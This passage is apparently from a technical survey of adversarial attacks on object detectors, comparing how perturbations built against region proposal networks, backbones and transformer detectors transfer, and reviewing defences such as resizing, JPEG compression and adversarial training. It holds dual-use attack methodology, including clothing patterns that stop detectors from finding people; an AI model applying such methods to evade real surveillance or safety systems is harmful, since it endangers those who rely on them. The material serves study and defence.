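DR nearly disables both two-stage detectors, although its surrogate has no RPN and does not share their ResNet-50 backbone. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that an attacker needs an RPN. The ordinary label loss is nearly as effective when run for 100 steps with momentum, leaving the five detectors at an average of 8.2%, compared with 6.9% for DR.

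With 20 steps, the classifier's label loss left a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN at 9.7% mAP. In TransRPN's test of an output loss, which used similar settings, a VGG16 RPN's score loss lowered the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN from 58% to 36%. Part of the gap comes from the 224 × 224 images that Lu and colleagues used with VGG16, since a similar detector scored only 28% on clean images of that size in the TransRPN experiments. Even from a clean score of 28%, the label loss would have removed about two-thirds of the mAP, while the RPN's score loss removed 38%. On this rough comparison, a classifier's output is a better target than an RPN's.

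The choice of surrogate classifier also matters. DR leaves the same five detectors at an average of 7.9% with ResNet-152 and 12.0% with Inception v3. This fits the backbone explanation if Inception v3's features are less similar to the detectors' features than ResNet-152's are, but the experiment doesn't measure that similarity.

### The case for the RPN

In TransRPN, a perturbation made with a ResNet-50 surrogate nearly disabled a Faster R-CNN with a VGG16 backbone, while an SSD with a ResNet-50 backbone but no RPN kept most of its accuracy. These results are hard to explain by a shared backbone alone, but they are what we would expect if transfer depended on the RPN.

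Image size could also produce this pattern. SSD detectors usually rescale each image to a fixed square, whereas Faster R-CNNs keep its proportions. The four Faster R-CNNs may have received the perturbation at nearly its original size, while the SSD received a shrunken copy. Chow and colleagues found that resizing removed most of R-AP's effect, but TransRPN might withstand resizing better. When Li and colleagues randomly shrank the attacked images to between 75% and 100% of their size and padded them, mAP rose only slightly. This weakens the explanation, though SSD can shrink images further and also change their proportions.

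Attacks on an RPN's scores or boxes barely transfer to single-stage detectors such as SSD, even though Li and colleagues argue that an RPN resembles a single-stage detector because both predict scores and boxes in a single pass. On single-stage detectors, neither the score loss on the ResNet surrogates nor the background patches from Faster R-CNNs did much more damage than random noise, possibly because heads with the same layout can rely on different features.

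Li and colleagues also compared TransRPN with DR at the same image size, 224 × 224 pixels. Averaged over nine detectors, DR reduced mAP from 23.4% to 11.6%, and TransRPN reduced it to 2.9%. The gap between the attacks was wider on detectors with an RPN. The four Faster R-CNNs kept 62% of their clean mAP under DR and 8% under TransRPN, while the five single-stage detectors kept 36% under DR and 17% under TransRPN.

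Lu and colleagues' results undercut this apparent support for the RPN's role. In their tests, the same kind of DR attack did the most damage to the two detectors with an RPN. If DR lacked something needed to defeat RPNs, it should have performed poorly in both sets of tests.

Equal image size also leaves many other differences between the methods:

- TransRPN's VGG16 was trained for detection and is the backbone of one of the targets, while DR's was trained only to classify.
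- TransRPN uses three feature maps and DR uses one.
- TransRPN lowers the similarity to the clean features, while DR flattens the map.
- The update rules, step sizes and numbers of steps differ.

Any of these could make TransRPN stronger.

Li and colleagues add that an RPN has the advantage of accepting images of any size, while a classifier requires a fixed size. But a VGG16 classifier has this limit because of its fully connected layers. DR computes its loss at Conv3-3, before those layers, so an attacker could run it on full-sized photographs.

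### Relevance maps as the common weakness

In *Relevance Attack on Detectors*, Chen, He and colleagues (2020) look for a weakness that detectors share in their relevance maps, which show how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. Different detectors tend to produce similar maps for the same image because they all depend on the pixels of the objects. Their attack, RAD, suppresses the surrogate detector's relevance map instead of its predictions, to try to disrupt other detectors' maps too.

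To compute a relevance map, the method starts at the outputs and passes relevance back one layer at a time. After a ReLU layer, unit $n$ with activation $a_n$ receives

$$R_n = \sum_m \frac{a_n w^+_{nm}}{\sum_{n'} a_{n'} w^+_{n'm}}\, R_m,$$

where $w^+_{nm}$ is the weight from unit $n$ to unit $m$ in the next layer, with negative weights set to zero. Suppose a unit with relevance 0.8 has two inputs with activations 2 and 1 and weights 0.5 and 3. Their contributions are 1 and 3, so they receive relevance of 0.2 and 0.6. Layers with negative values need a slightly different rule.

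Existing methods for explaining a classifier covered one output at a time, so Chen and colleagues extended one of them to cover several boxes at once. Their attack, RAD, targets the class outputs of 20 high-confidence boxes. In a preliminary test on a Faster R-CNN, attacking class outputs worked much better than attacking box sizes, reducing mAP to 20.5% rather than 32.5%.

The final attack takes 10 steps with a perturbation limit of 16 out of 255. At each step, it averages the gradient over several copies of the image with the pixel values divided by 1, 2, 4 and so on, a method borrowed from attacks on classifiers. The table gives mAP in per cent on the 5,000 COCO validation images, with YOLOv3 as the surrogate. "Noise" means resizing plus Gaussian noise. The paper lists CD-painting among the attacks computed on classifiers.

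| Detector | Backbone | Clean | Noise | CD-painting | DAG | RAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD512 | VGG16 | 29.3 | 24.9 | 16.4 | 20.8 | 14.6 |
| RetinaNet | ResNet-101 | 38.1 | 31.2 | 21.3 | 22.8 | 16.3 |
| EfficientDet | EfficientNet | 53.9 | 48.6 | 42.3 | 40.6 | 35.0 |
| Faster R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 40.7 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 23.4 | 17.0 |
| Mask R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 42.1 | 35.0 | 26.6 | 26.8 | 20.4 |
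| Cascade R-CNN | ResNet-101 | 42.5 | 34.3 | 24.5 | 25.6 | 19.1 |
| Cascade Mask R-CNN | ResNeXt-101 | 45.7 | 37.5 | 28.9 | 28.9 | 22.3 |
| Hybrid Task Cascade | ResNeXt-101 | 46.9 | 38.8 | 29.5 | 31.0 | 23.8 |

The last five detectors are two-stage, and they lose between 49% and 58% of their clean mAP to a perturbation from a surrogate without an RPN. The paper's claim that the mAP of all eight detectors more than halved isn't quite right, since Hybrid Task Cascade keeps 51% and EfficientDet 65%. Noise and resizing alone lower mAP by 4 to 9 points, so the attack accounts for only part of the total drop. CD-painting does slightly more damage than DAG on average, so a classifier can again match a detector as a surrogate.

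Not all of RAD's advantage over DAG comes from relevance maps. Mean mAP across the eight detectors is 27.5% under DAG, 25.0% under RAD without averaging over darker copies, and 21.1% under full RAD. If DAG ran without this averaging, as in its original form, the averaging accounts for more than half of the difference between DAG and full RAD.

Relevance maps can't show whether the RPN or the backbone carries the attack either, because they are calculated through every layer from the outputs to the pixels. Comparing surrogates is more informative. Chen and colleagues attacked two segmentation models with ResNeXt-101 backbones, Cascade Mask R-CNN and Hybrid Task Cascade, whose mask mAP on clean images was 39.4% and 40.8%. Attacks made with Mask R-CNN, which has an RPN and the same backbone architecture, reduced mAP to 11.1% and 11.8%. Attacks made with RetinaNet, which has no RPN and uses ResNet-101,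 reduced it to 11.9% and 12.9%, so having both an RPN and a matching backbone lowered mAP by only about one more point. Attacks made with YOLOv3 reduced it only to 18.6% and 20.3%, perhaps because YOLOv3's Darknet backbone is less similar to ResNeXt-101.

### Changing the head and the backbone separately

Li, Chen and Hu (2023), in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors*, came closest to a controlled comparison. They combined three kinds of detector with two backbones, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-T, and tested perturbations from each of the six models on all the others. The detectors were Faster R-CNN, the only one with an RPN; FCOS, a single-stage detector without anchors; and DN-DETR, which uses a transformer to predict a set of objects directly. They generated the perturbations by attacking the detector's classification loss with 20 PGD steps and a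 limit of 4/255.

The next table shows how much mAP the ConvNeXt-T Faster R-CNN keeps at the 0.5 threshold, in per cent. Its clean score is 55.4%.

| Surrogate | Same backbone as target? | Has an RPN? | Target's mAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | Yes | Yes | 32.4 |
| FCOS, ConvNeXt-T | Yes | No | 36.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | No | Yes | 41.0 |
| FCOS, ResNet-50 | No | No | 41.8 |
| DN-DETR, ResNet-50 | No | No | 42.6 |

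Changing an FCOS surrogate's backbone from ResNet-50 to the target's own backbone lowers the target's score by 5.5 points. Keeping ResNet-50 but changing the surrogate from FCOS to Faster R-CNN, which shares the target's RPN design, lowers the score by only 0.8 points. When the target is the ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN, the three ConvNeXt-T surrogates leave its score between 34.3% and 35.1%, so matching the head again changes the score by less than one point.

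The pattern is weaker when DN-DETR with ResNet-50 is the target. Perturbations made on the other two ResNet-50 detectors leave it at about 34%, and those made on the ConvNeXt-T version of DN-DETR leave it at 35.3%, so the advantage of sharing a backbone is only about 1.4 points. Li, Chen and Hu conclude that perturbations transfer more easily between heads than between backbones. All these examples support that conclusion, but the margins vary widely.

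These results may not carry over fully to ordinary detectors. The researchers had trained all six models on attacked images to make them robust (adversarial training). Detectors with the same backbone also started from the same robust classifier weights, and their backbones were then trained at a tenth of the normal learning rate. These backbones probably remained much more alike than those of two separately developed detectors, which makes it easier for attacks to transfer between them.

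White-box tests of the same models show a similar pattern. With ResNet-50, the three detectors score 25.2% to 27.7% mAP under attack, despite their very different heads. With ConvNeXt-T, they score 31.7% to 32.4%. Some of this gain comes from better detection overall, since clean mAP also rises by 3 to 7 points. But the share of clean mAP that survives the attack rises too, from 52–56% to 58–62%.

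In a separate experiment on PASCAL VOC, Li, Chen and Hu froze a robust backbone completely and trained only the rest of a Faster R-CNN. The detector kept 30.0% mAP under attack, compared with 32.2% when they also tuned the backbone and no more than 20.0% when the backbone started from ordinary weights. So most of the benefit came from backbone weights that detector training had not changed.

The researchers suggest that a perturbation grows as it passes through the layers, so early layers have the most influence on its final size. To test this, they split a ResNet-50 classifier into two halves and applied adversarial training to one half at a time. The classifier's accuracy under attack was 38.6% when they trained the early half and 9.9% when they trained the late half. This supports the idea that early layers matter, but both halves would be part of a detector's backbone, so the test provides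 little evidence about the RPN.

In their error analysis, the attack mainly caused missed objects and false detections on background in all three kinds of detector. Two of the three have no RPN, so these errors can occur without spoiled proposals, although one might expect spoiled proposals to cause them.

### Experiments that could settle the question

A fair test of the surrogate would change only the weights of a VGG16 backbone and keep TransRPN's loss, layers, pixel limit, number of steps and image size. It would compare weights from an ImageNet classifier, a Faster R-CNN and an SSD, with both detectors initialized from that classifier. If perturbations from all three backbones transferred equally well, detection training would be irrelevant. If those from the two detector backbones transferred better than those from the classifier, detection training in general would matter. Only an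 advantage for the Faster R-CNN backbone over the SSD one would suggest that training with an RPN adds something. The targets would have to include both kinds of detector, so that neither surrogate had an advantage from matching them.

Another test would isolate the heads by freezing one backbone and training two RPNs on it from different random starting weights, along with an SSD-style head that reads the same feature map. Since $B_1$ and $B_2$ are then identical, any loss of transfer must come from differences between the heads. If an attack on one RPN's scores defeated the other RPN and the SSD-style head, it would support Li and colleagues' argument about likeness. If it failed, a shared design would not be enough for the attack to transfer. The setup resembles a step in Ren and colleagues' training procedure, which trains the RPN's own layers on a frozen backbone.

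Swapping proposals between the clean and attacked versions of an image can help show which part of the detector fails. The detector runs on the clean image and saves its 300 boxes. It then runs on the attacked image, but the second stage pools the attacked features inside the saved boxes. The reverse test pools clean features inside boxes from the attacked image. The scores below are invented to show how the results would distinguish between the explanations.

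| Proposals from | Features from | mAP if bad proposals do the damage | mAP if bad features do the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | Clean image | 58 | 58 |
| Attacked image | Clean image | 5 | 50 |
| Clean image | Attacked image | 50 | 5 |
| Attacked image | Attacked image | 2 | 2 |

Hosang and colleagues found a drop of only about 10 points when they chose boxes without looking at the image, so a much larger drop in the second row would mean that the perturbation steers boxes away from objects.

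Both mixed rows could also be low, which would mean that bad proposals and bad features are each enough to ruin detection. This seems the most likely result for TransRPN, because its loss corrupts the feature map that both stages use. Restoring the RPN's proposals would then recover few detections, even though the RPN had failed too.

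## How far the attacks reach other kinds of detector

Many newer detectors have no RPN. An attacker can't compute R-AP on them because the attack's loss uses RPN scores and offsets. The attacker can still compute R-AP on a Faster R-CNN and try the altered image on any other detector. When a paper calls RPN attacks narrow, "narrow" can mean either that they need an RPN to run or that their perturbations transfer poorly, and the evidence for these two claims is different.

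### What replaces the RPN

Anchor-free detectors such as FCOS predict boxes directly from positions on the feature map. For a position $(x, y)$ in the image, FCOS outputs class scores and the distances $l, t, r, b$ to the object's left, top, right and bottom edges, so the box runs from $(x-l,\, y-t)$ to $(x+r,\, y+b)$. For the 346 × 210 example box from the first section, the position (400, 300) should output distances of about 147, 118, 198 and 92 pixels. FCOS still ranks its boxes and applies NMS, but the surviving boxes are the final detections.

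Losses like R-AP's are easy to adapt to these heads. The background patches described earlier worked this way on SSD and YOLO, using class scores instead of objectness scores.

DETR ("detection transformer") has no anchors and no NMS. A transformer encoder processes the backbone's features, and a decoder reads them with 100 learned queries, which are vectors that stay the same for every image. Each query outputs one box and either a class or "no object". All 100 queries reach the decoder whatever the image contains, so a perturbation has to change what the queries output because it can't remove an object's query.

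Sparse R-CNN applies a similar idea to boxes. It starts from a set of learned boxes that is the same for every image, pools the features inside each box and refines the boxes over several stages. A perturbation can still mislead the refinement.

The optional two-stage version of Deformable DETR, a faster successor to DETR, comes closest to having an RPN. Its encoder scores every position as object or background and predicts a box there, and the 300 highest-scoring boxes become starting points for the decoder's queries. Later transformer detectors such as DINO also select starting points by score.

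| Design | Source of candidate boxes | Does a score decide which ones reach a later stage? |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | RPN | Yes, after NMS |
| FCOS | Every position on the feature maps | There is no later stage |
| DETR | Learned queries | No |
| Sparse R-CNN | Learned boxes | No |
| Two-stage Deformable DETR | Encoder | Yes, without NMS |

The missing NMS step could matter for an attack that raises background scores. In an RPN, NMS deletes most of the near-identical false boxes around a patch. Without NMS, these boxes could fill many of the 300 places. The decoder might correct for this, since its queries can move away from a poor starting box.

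No published attack seems to target the encoder's selection step specifically. Nazeri, Zhao and Pisu (2024), in *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Detection Transformers*, attacked only plain DETR, which has no such step.

### LGP and the case against attacking one component

*Towards Generic and Controllable Attacks Against Object Detection* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2023) argues that an attack tied to one component is useless against detectors without that component. DAG changes the RPN's NMS threshold and R-AP selects proposals by their RPN scores, but DETR has neither step.

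They also object that such attacks treat objects unevenly. If a bus has 60 positive proposals and a distant dog has two, R-AP's loss has 30 times as many terms for the bus as for the dog.

An alternative, LGP (local perturbations with adaptively global attacks), uses only the boxes and class scores that a detector outputs before any final NMS. For each object, it selects the five boxes that overlap the object most and the five with the highest scores. At every step, it finds the boxes in the new output that best match the original selection, so it keeps attacking the same targets as the image changes. On Faster R-CNN, it starts with an average of 34 targets per image, compared with about 2,000 for an attack on every box.

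With $N$ targets, LGP minimises

$$L = \frac{1}{N}\sum_n \left(L_{\text{shape},n} + L_{\text{loc},n}\right) + \sum_n L_{\text{cls},n}.$$

On COCO, the shape loss pulls each box's width and height towards a tenth of their values. At that size, the example box would be about 35 × 21 pixels and have an IoU of 0.01 with the dog. The location loss is the box's IoU with its object minus the distance between their centres, and the class loss raises the score for background. LGP penalises changes to the image instead of setting a fixed pixel limit, and the penalty is weaker near the centres of objects than in the background.

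Li and colleagues used almost the same settings to attack sixteen detectors. The table gives their COCO mAP, in per cent, at an IoU threshold of 0.5 for the detectors with a ResNet-50 backbone.

| Detector | Has an RPN? | Clean | Under LGP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | Yes | 51.0 | 1.5 |
| Cascade R-CNN | Yes | 51.3 | 0.8 |
| SABL Faster R-CNN | Yes | 50.7 | 3.1 |
| Sparse R-CNN | No | 47.6 | 10.4 |
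| RepPoints | No | 49.0 | 5.0 |
| TOOD | No | 51.8 | 5.9 |
| VFNet | No | 51.3 | 11.2 |
| Deformable DETR | No | 60.7 | 12.3 |

Sparse R-CNN is the most informative case because it loses 78% of its mAP even though no perturbation can alter its starting boxes. An attacker therefore doesn't need to alter the initial proposals to disable a detector.

The three detectors with an RPN lose the most on COCO, but not on DOTA, a set of aerial photographs with rotated boxes. On DOTA, three of the four two-stage detectors keep 20% to 24% mAP, while the other four detectors keep 4% to 11%.

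LGP's main advantage is that it works on many kinds of detector, since specialised attacks come close to it or beat it on the detectors they suit. On Faster R-CNN, DAG lowers mAP to 3.3% and LGP lowers it to 1.5%. On Oriented R-CNN, a two-stage detector for DOTA, R-AP lowers mAP from 83.3% to 9.5%, DAG to 4.5% and LGP to 4.0%. On RepPoints, CWA, an attack that weights the loss by class, lowers mAP to 2.4%, and LGP lowers it to 5.0%. LGP is slow on single-stage detectors because it has to sort through thousands of boxes at every step. It takes 21 seconds per image on RepPoints and under 4 seconds on Faster R-CNN.

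These are all white-box results. To test transfer, Li and colleagues computed perturbations on a Faster R-CNN and applied them to three single-stage detectors (ATSS, FCOS and GFL) and to DetectoRS, which has an RPN. The values are mAP in per cent.

| Attack on Faster R-CNN | DetectoRS | GFL | FCOS | ATSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.0 | 59.0 | 54.0 | 54.0 |
| PGD on class scores | 44.4 | 43.7 | 32.2 | 29.5 |
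| PGD on box offsets | 41.7 | 43.1 | 22.6 | 17.8 |
| TOG | 41.4 | 42.7 | 27.5 | 20.0 |
| DAG | 27.6 | 32.7 | 10.6 | 11.8 |
| LGP | 30.5 | 34.2 | 10.9 | 10.1 |
| LGP, three backbones combined | 17.5 | 15.6 | 8.8 | 3.8 |

DAG needs an RPN to supply its targets, yet it transfers as well as LGP, reducing the four detectors to an average mAP of 20.7%, compared with 21.4% for LGP. An attack that runs on every detector therefore doesn't necessarily produce perturbations that transfer better. Having an RPN doesn't make the target more vulnerable here either, since DAG removes about 80% of the mAP of ATSS and FCOS, which have no RPN, but only 55% of the mAP of DetectoRS, which has one.

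This fits poorly with Chow and colleagues' tests, where R-AP and DAG had little effect on SSD and YOLOv3. However, TransRPN's feature loss badly degraded SSD, YOLO and the segmentation model YOLACT. DAG caused an average drop of 1.5 points in Chow and colleagues' tests but 36 in the LGP paper, so the conditions of a test can matter more than the component an attack targets.

### Transfer to and from detection transformers

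Nazeri and colleagues computed perturbations on four versions of DETR, with ResNet-50 or ResNet-101 backbones, and tested them on the other versions and on a ResNet-50 Faster R-CNN with a feature pyramid. They attacked DETR's class predictions and reported a transfer rate, which divides the target's loss of average precision (AP) by the surrogate's:

$$\mathrm{TR} = \frac{\mathrm{AP}^{\text{target}}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{AP}^{\text{target}}_{\text{attacked}}}{\mathrm{AP}^{\text{surrogate}}_{\text{clean}} - \mathrm{AP}^{\text{surrogate}}_{\text{attacked}}}.$$

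Multiplying this rate by the surrogate's loss gives the damage to Faster R-CNN. The table shows this calculation for perturbations from the ResNet-50 DETR on COCO, with losses in percentage points. C&W looks for a small change that still causes an error. The last row is an attack the researchers designed for DETR.

| Attack | Surrogate's loss | Transfer rate to Faster R-CNN | Faster R-CNN's loss |
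|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 12.7 | 66.9% | 8.5 |
| PGD | 32.5 | 54.8% | 17.8 |
| C&W | 31.5 | 66.7% | 21.0 |
| DETR-specific | 33.6 | 43.5% | 14.6 |

The one-step attack does the least damage to Faster R-CNN. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that it transfers best to that detector, but its transfer rate is highest only because it does so little damage to the surrogate.

A transfer rate above 100% can be misleading too. PGD has a rate of 106% on the ResNet-101 DETR because that detector started with a higher AP. Both versions end up with an AP of 9% to 10%.

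Changing DETR's backbone from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101 does not weaken the attack, while keeping ResNet-50 and changing the detector to Faster R-CNN roughly halves its effect. This is evidence against the backbone alone determining transfer. ResNet-50 and ResNet-101 are similar, though, and an attack on DETR's final predictions may overfit to its decoder. On KITTI, a set of driving images, PGD's transfer rate to Faster R-CNN rises to 78%, but the detector still scores about 29 points, down from 55.3.

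Nazeri and colleagues didn't test transfer from Faster R-CNN to DETR. In a similar test by Li and colleagues, an LGP perturbation generated on Faster R-CNN lowered Deformable DETR's score from 60.7% to 25.8%, a relative drop of 57%.

The paper's table for the opposite direction probably contains an error. It lists Faster R-CNN at 12.3% and Deformable DETR at 38.6% under a perturbation computed on Deformable DETR, but elsewhere in the paper 12.3% is Deformable DETR's white-box score. If the two values were swapped, Faster R-CNN falls only from 51.0% to 38.6%, a relative drop of 24%. The same imbalance appears on DOTA, where perturbations transferred from Oriented R-CNN to a transformer detector cause a 62% drop, compared with 38% in the other direction.

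Combining attacks on Faster R-CNN and TOOD lowers Deformable DETR's score to 8.9%, while attacking Deformable DETR itself lowers it to 12.3%. Li and colleagues combine the attacks by running one on the other's output, so the extra steps and distortion may explain part of the larger drop.

Huang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *AdvSerial*, tested whether clothing patterns computed to fool one detector also fool others. They counted an attack as successful when the detector failed to find the person. Patterns computed on YOLO models succeeded against Faster R-CNN in 3.81% to 29.90% of cases and against D-DETR, a transformer detector, in 16.19% to 61.90%. Patterns computed on D-DETR succeeded against YOLO models in 74.10% to 74.67% of cases.

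The bottom of the Faster R-CNN range shows no transfer, because plain white, grey and random patches already succeed in about 5% to 6% of cases. The top is uncertain because another table in the paper lists a 79.24% success rate for a YOLOv2 pattern against Faster R-CNN at an IoU threshold of 0.5, and the paper doesn't explain the difference.

Huang and colleagues attribute the weak transfer to mismatched architectures, such as different detection heads. Both targets have a ResNet-50 backbone, so the backbone architecture alone doesn't explain why D-DETR fares worse than Faster R-CNN. There is no figure for plain patches on D-DETR, and the detector may simply miss more people even without an attack.

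The transformer is the better surrogate in these tests but the worse one in LGP's. The two sets of tests compare it with different surrogates (YOLO models here, Faster R-CNN and Oriented R-CNN in LGP's) and use different attacks and measures of success, so they don't support a general rule about which direction of transfer is easier.

### An 80% success rate

*Distortion-Aware Adversarial Attacks on Bounding Boxes of Object Detectors* (Pham, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) reports much stronger transfer. Its attack follows the gradient of a detector's whole training loss but changes only the pixels inside the boxes the detector currently predicts. With YOLOv8x as the surrogate, the reported success rates are 80.44% on Faster R-CNN, 84.37% on RetinaNet and 73.61% on a detector with a Swin Transformer.

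The success rate is the relative drop in mAP, not the share of images or objects on which the attack works. Faster R-CNN's mAP falls from 27.20% to 5.32%, so the success rate is (27.20 − 5.32)/27.20, or 80.44%.

Pham and colleagues set the detectors' confidence threshold to 0.50, which is unusual when measuring mAP. Suppose a detector finds all ten dogs in a test set, each with a confidence of 0.6, and makes no false detections. If an attack lowers every confidence to 0.4, ordinary average precision stays at 100% because the ranking hasn't changed, but with a threshold of 0.5 it drops to zero. Lowering confidence is much easier than hiding an object or outranking it with false detections, so the threshold makes the attack look more effective.

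There is no fixed pixel limit either. Pham and colleagues measure distortion through the correlation $\rho$ between the clean and altered images. If the perturbation is unrelated to the image content and the image's pixel values have a standard deviation $\sigma$, the root-mean-square change is

$$\mathrm{RMS} = \sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{\rho^2} - 1}.$$

In their example photograph of a bear, $\rho$ is 0.9996 for the smallest YOLOv8 model and 0.9436 for the largest, YOLOv8x. With a plausible $\sigma$ of 60, the changes would be about 1.7 and 21 out of 255. The change for YOLOv8x would exceed TransRPN's limit of 15 and correspond to a PSNR of about 22 dB. Pham and colleagues suggest that perturbations from YOLOv8x transfer best because larger models produce more general perturbations, but the larger change to the image could also explain this.

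The 16% they give for DAG is the relative drop of an R-FCN from 76.4% to 63.9% in Xie and colleagues' experiments. That result came from a different detector, a different dataset and far less distortion, so it isn't directly comparable with theirs.

In a second comparison, Pham and colleagues appear to have swapped two columns. They list DAG's and UEA's white-box results on Faster R-CNN as single-stage results, and their transfer results on SSD300 as two-stage results. They conclude that both attacks are weaker on two-stage detectors, but in the original experiments both were weaker on SSD300, which is a single-stage detector.

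### Why the figures can't form a ranking

Chow and colleagues give the clearest example of how changing one test condition can change the ranking of attacks. Their resizing test, described earlier for R-AP, also covered three other attacks. Every image went through the same Faster R-CNN, so neither the backbone nor the RPN changed. The table gives mAP under attack, in per cent. Clean images score between 65% and 68%.

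| Attack and original size in pixels | 300 | 400 | 500 | 600 | 700 | 800 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TOG, 600 | 50.2 | 29.5 | 15.1 | 2.6 | 6.8 | 3.9 |
| DAG, 600 | 62.9 | 59.8 | 46.6 | 2.8 | 31.0 | 13.8 |
| UEA, 300 | 3.9 | 11.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 | 16.3 | 17.3 |

UEA is the weakest of these attacks at 600 pixels but by far the strongest at 300. R-AP does slightly more damage than DAG at 300 pixels and about the same at 600, where R-AP leaves 4.8%. At 800 pixels R-AP is much weaker than DAG, leaving 50.1%, over 36 points more.

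Even small changes in image size can weaken an attack. TOG leaves a YOLOv3 with a Darknet backbone at 0.6% when the image stays at 416 pixels, but at 14.9% when it shrinks to 384 and 11.0% when it grows to 448.

Enlarging an attacked image usually preserves more of the attack than shrinking it, which Chow and colleagues attribute to the loss of fine detail. This could make attacks appear to transfer better in one direction than the other, even between nearly identical detectors. TOG perturbations from SSD300 lower SSD512's score by 41 points, while those from SSD512 lower SSD300's by only 18, although both detectors have the same design and a VGG16 backbone.

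Image size may also partly explain why R-AP appears to fail on single-stage models. The perturbations came from 600-pixel images, but SSD and YOLOv3 received images of 300 to 512 pixels. At 300, 400 and 500 pixels, R-AP lowers the score of even its own Faster R-CNN by only 7 to 14 points. Resizing may therefore have removed much of the attack's effect before the single-stage models processed the images.

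Resizing is a less convincing explanation for TOG's poor transfer to SSD512. TOG still lowers the score of the Faster R-CNN it attacks directly by 53 points at 500 pixels, but the perturbations made for Faster R-CNN lower SSD512's score by less than 2 points.

The amount of distortion can change a ranking just as easily. In Chow and colleagues' tests, UEA transfers best from Faster R-CNN to all four single-stage detectors, but it changes some pixels by up to 87 out of 255, compared with 8 for TOG and 6 for DAG. In the LGP paper, a PGD attack on Faster R-CNN's boxes reduces mAP to 14.3% with a pixel-change limit of 2 and to 2.4% with a limit of 8. That difference is larger than the gap between most of the attacks in the paper.

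The same result can give different rates under different formulas. Pham and colleagues' attack from YOLOv8x lowers Faster R-CNN's score by about 23 points, which they report as a success rate of 80%. YOLOv8x loses 40 points, so Nazeri and colleagues' formula would give a transfer rate of about 56%. Nazeri and colleagues describe almost the same rate, 55% from DETR to Faster R-CNN, as limited transfer.

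The IoU threshold has a similar effect on success rates that count missed people. In AdvSerial's tests, a plain white patch succeeds against Faster R-CNN in 5.5% of cases at a threshold of 0.5 and in 72% at 0.9, because at the stricter threshold a person counts as missed even if the box is only slightly misplaced.

The choice of backbones can also affect whether an attack appears to reach another kind of detector. In Pham and colleagues' COCO tests, perturbations from RetinaNet, which has no RPN but shares Faster R-CNN's ResNet-50 backbone, lower Faster R-CNN's score from 27.9% to 2.1%. Perturbations from the Swin Transformer detector lower it to 11.3%. Testing only RetinaNet and Faster R-CNN would suggest almost complete transfer between single-stage and two-stage detectors.

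## Defences and what they protect

Resizing an image before detection weakens some attacks on the RPN, as Chow and colleagues found with R-AP, so it could serve as a simple defence. Other defences change the detector's training or check its output. Researchers have tested most of these only against attacks on a detector's final classes and boxes, so it is less clear how well they protect the RPN.

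### Changing the image before detection

In *TransRPN*, Li and colleagues tried two input transformations against their own attack on an RPN's backbone features. The first was the random shrinking and padding mentioned earlier, a defence from work on image classifiers. It raised mAP only slightly, even when it shrank images to 75% of their original size.

The second defence was JPEG compression, which discards fine detail. At quality 20, the lowest setting Li and colleagues tried, mAP stayed below 25% for perturbations from the VGG16 surrogate, compared with 34% to 63% for the same detectors on clean images. However, they plot results only for attacked images, and compression this heavy probably lowers mAP on clean images too, so the perturbation may not account for the whole loss.

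These tests used fixed perturbations, which the attacker had computed without considering the defence. Such a test can show that a defence fails, as these two largely did, but not that it works, because an attacker who knows about the defence can compute a different perturbation. For example, if a defence halves an image's width by averaging neighbouring pixels, a pattern that alternates between +8 and −8 from one column to the next disappears, but one that alternates every four columns keeps its full strength.

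If the defence applies a random transformation $T$, an adaptive attacker can minimise the average loss over many transformations:

$$\min_\delta \; \mathbb{E}_T\left[L(T(x+\delta))\right].$$

ShapeShifter used the same idea to make its stop sign work at many sizes and angles. JPEG compression is harder to handle because its rounding step has no useful gradient, but the attacker can ignore the rounding when computing the gradient. R-AP's weakness to resizing is therefore poor evidence that resizing would stop an attacker who expected it. Li and colleagues tried random resizing while computing TransRPN perturbations, but they report results only for undefended detectors.

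*AdROD* (2026) presents an ensemble defence for driving that also works with Faster R-CNN, and its tests include two adaptive attacks. One version of the defence uses changes over time to locate adversarial patches. Its test attacks alter one object per frame, so the results may not carry over to a faint perturbation across the whole image.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training replaces the clean training images with attacked ones, recomputed as the network's weights change. *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection* (Zhang and Wang, 2019) adapted it to detectors, which have a classification loss and a localisation loss. The paper found that an attack on either loss also harmed the other task, because both tasks use the same backbone. But the gradients of the two losses differed in size and often in direction.

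In a two-pixel example of the conflict, the gradient of the classification loss is (3, −1) and that of the localisation loss is (−1, 2). The table shows how a step of one unit per pixel changes each loss.

| Loss under attack | Step | Classification loss | Localisation loss | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | (+1, −1) | +4 | −3 | +1 |
| Localisation | (−1, +1) | −4 | +3 | −1 |
| Sum of both | (+1, +1) | +2 | +1 | +3 |

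The step against the sum raises the total most, but it harms each task less than the step designed for that task. Zhang and Wang wanted training images that were as damaging as possible for one task at a time. For each image, their method:

1. starts from a random point within the pixel limit;
2. takes one step that raises the classification loss and, separately, one that raises the localisation loss;
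3. computes the total loss for both altered images and keeps the image with the higher total;
4. updates the detector's weights to lower the total loss on that image.

In the example, the method would keep the classification step. The next table gives mAP, in per cent, for an SSD with a VGG16 backbone on PASCAL VOC. The attacks used in training and testing could change each pixel by at most 8 out of 255.

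| Training images | Clean | Classification attack | Localisation attack | DAG | R-AP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 72.1 | 1.5 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 6.6 |
| Attacked through classification | 46.7 | 21.8 | 32.2 | 28.0 | 43.4 |
| Attacked through localisation | 51.9 | 23.7 | 26.5 | 17.2 | 43.6 |
| Attacked through the sum | 38.7 | 18.3 | 27.2 | 26.4 | 40.8 |
| Zhang and Wang's method | 48.0 | 29.1 | 31.9 | 28.5 | 44.9 |

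Zhang and Wang's method keeps far more accuracy under attack than ordinary training does, but it reduces accuracy on clean images by 24 points. On COCO, it lowers the same detector's clean score from 39.8% to 27.8% and raises its score under R-AP from 2.8% to 16.5%.

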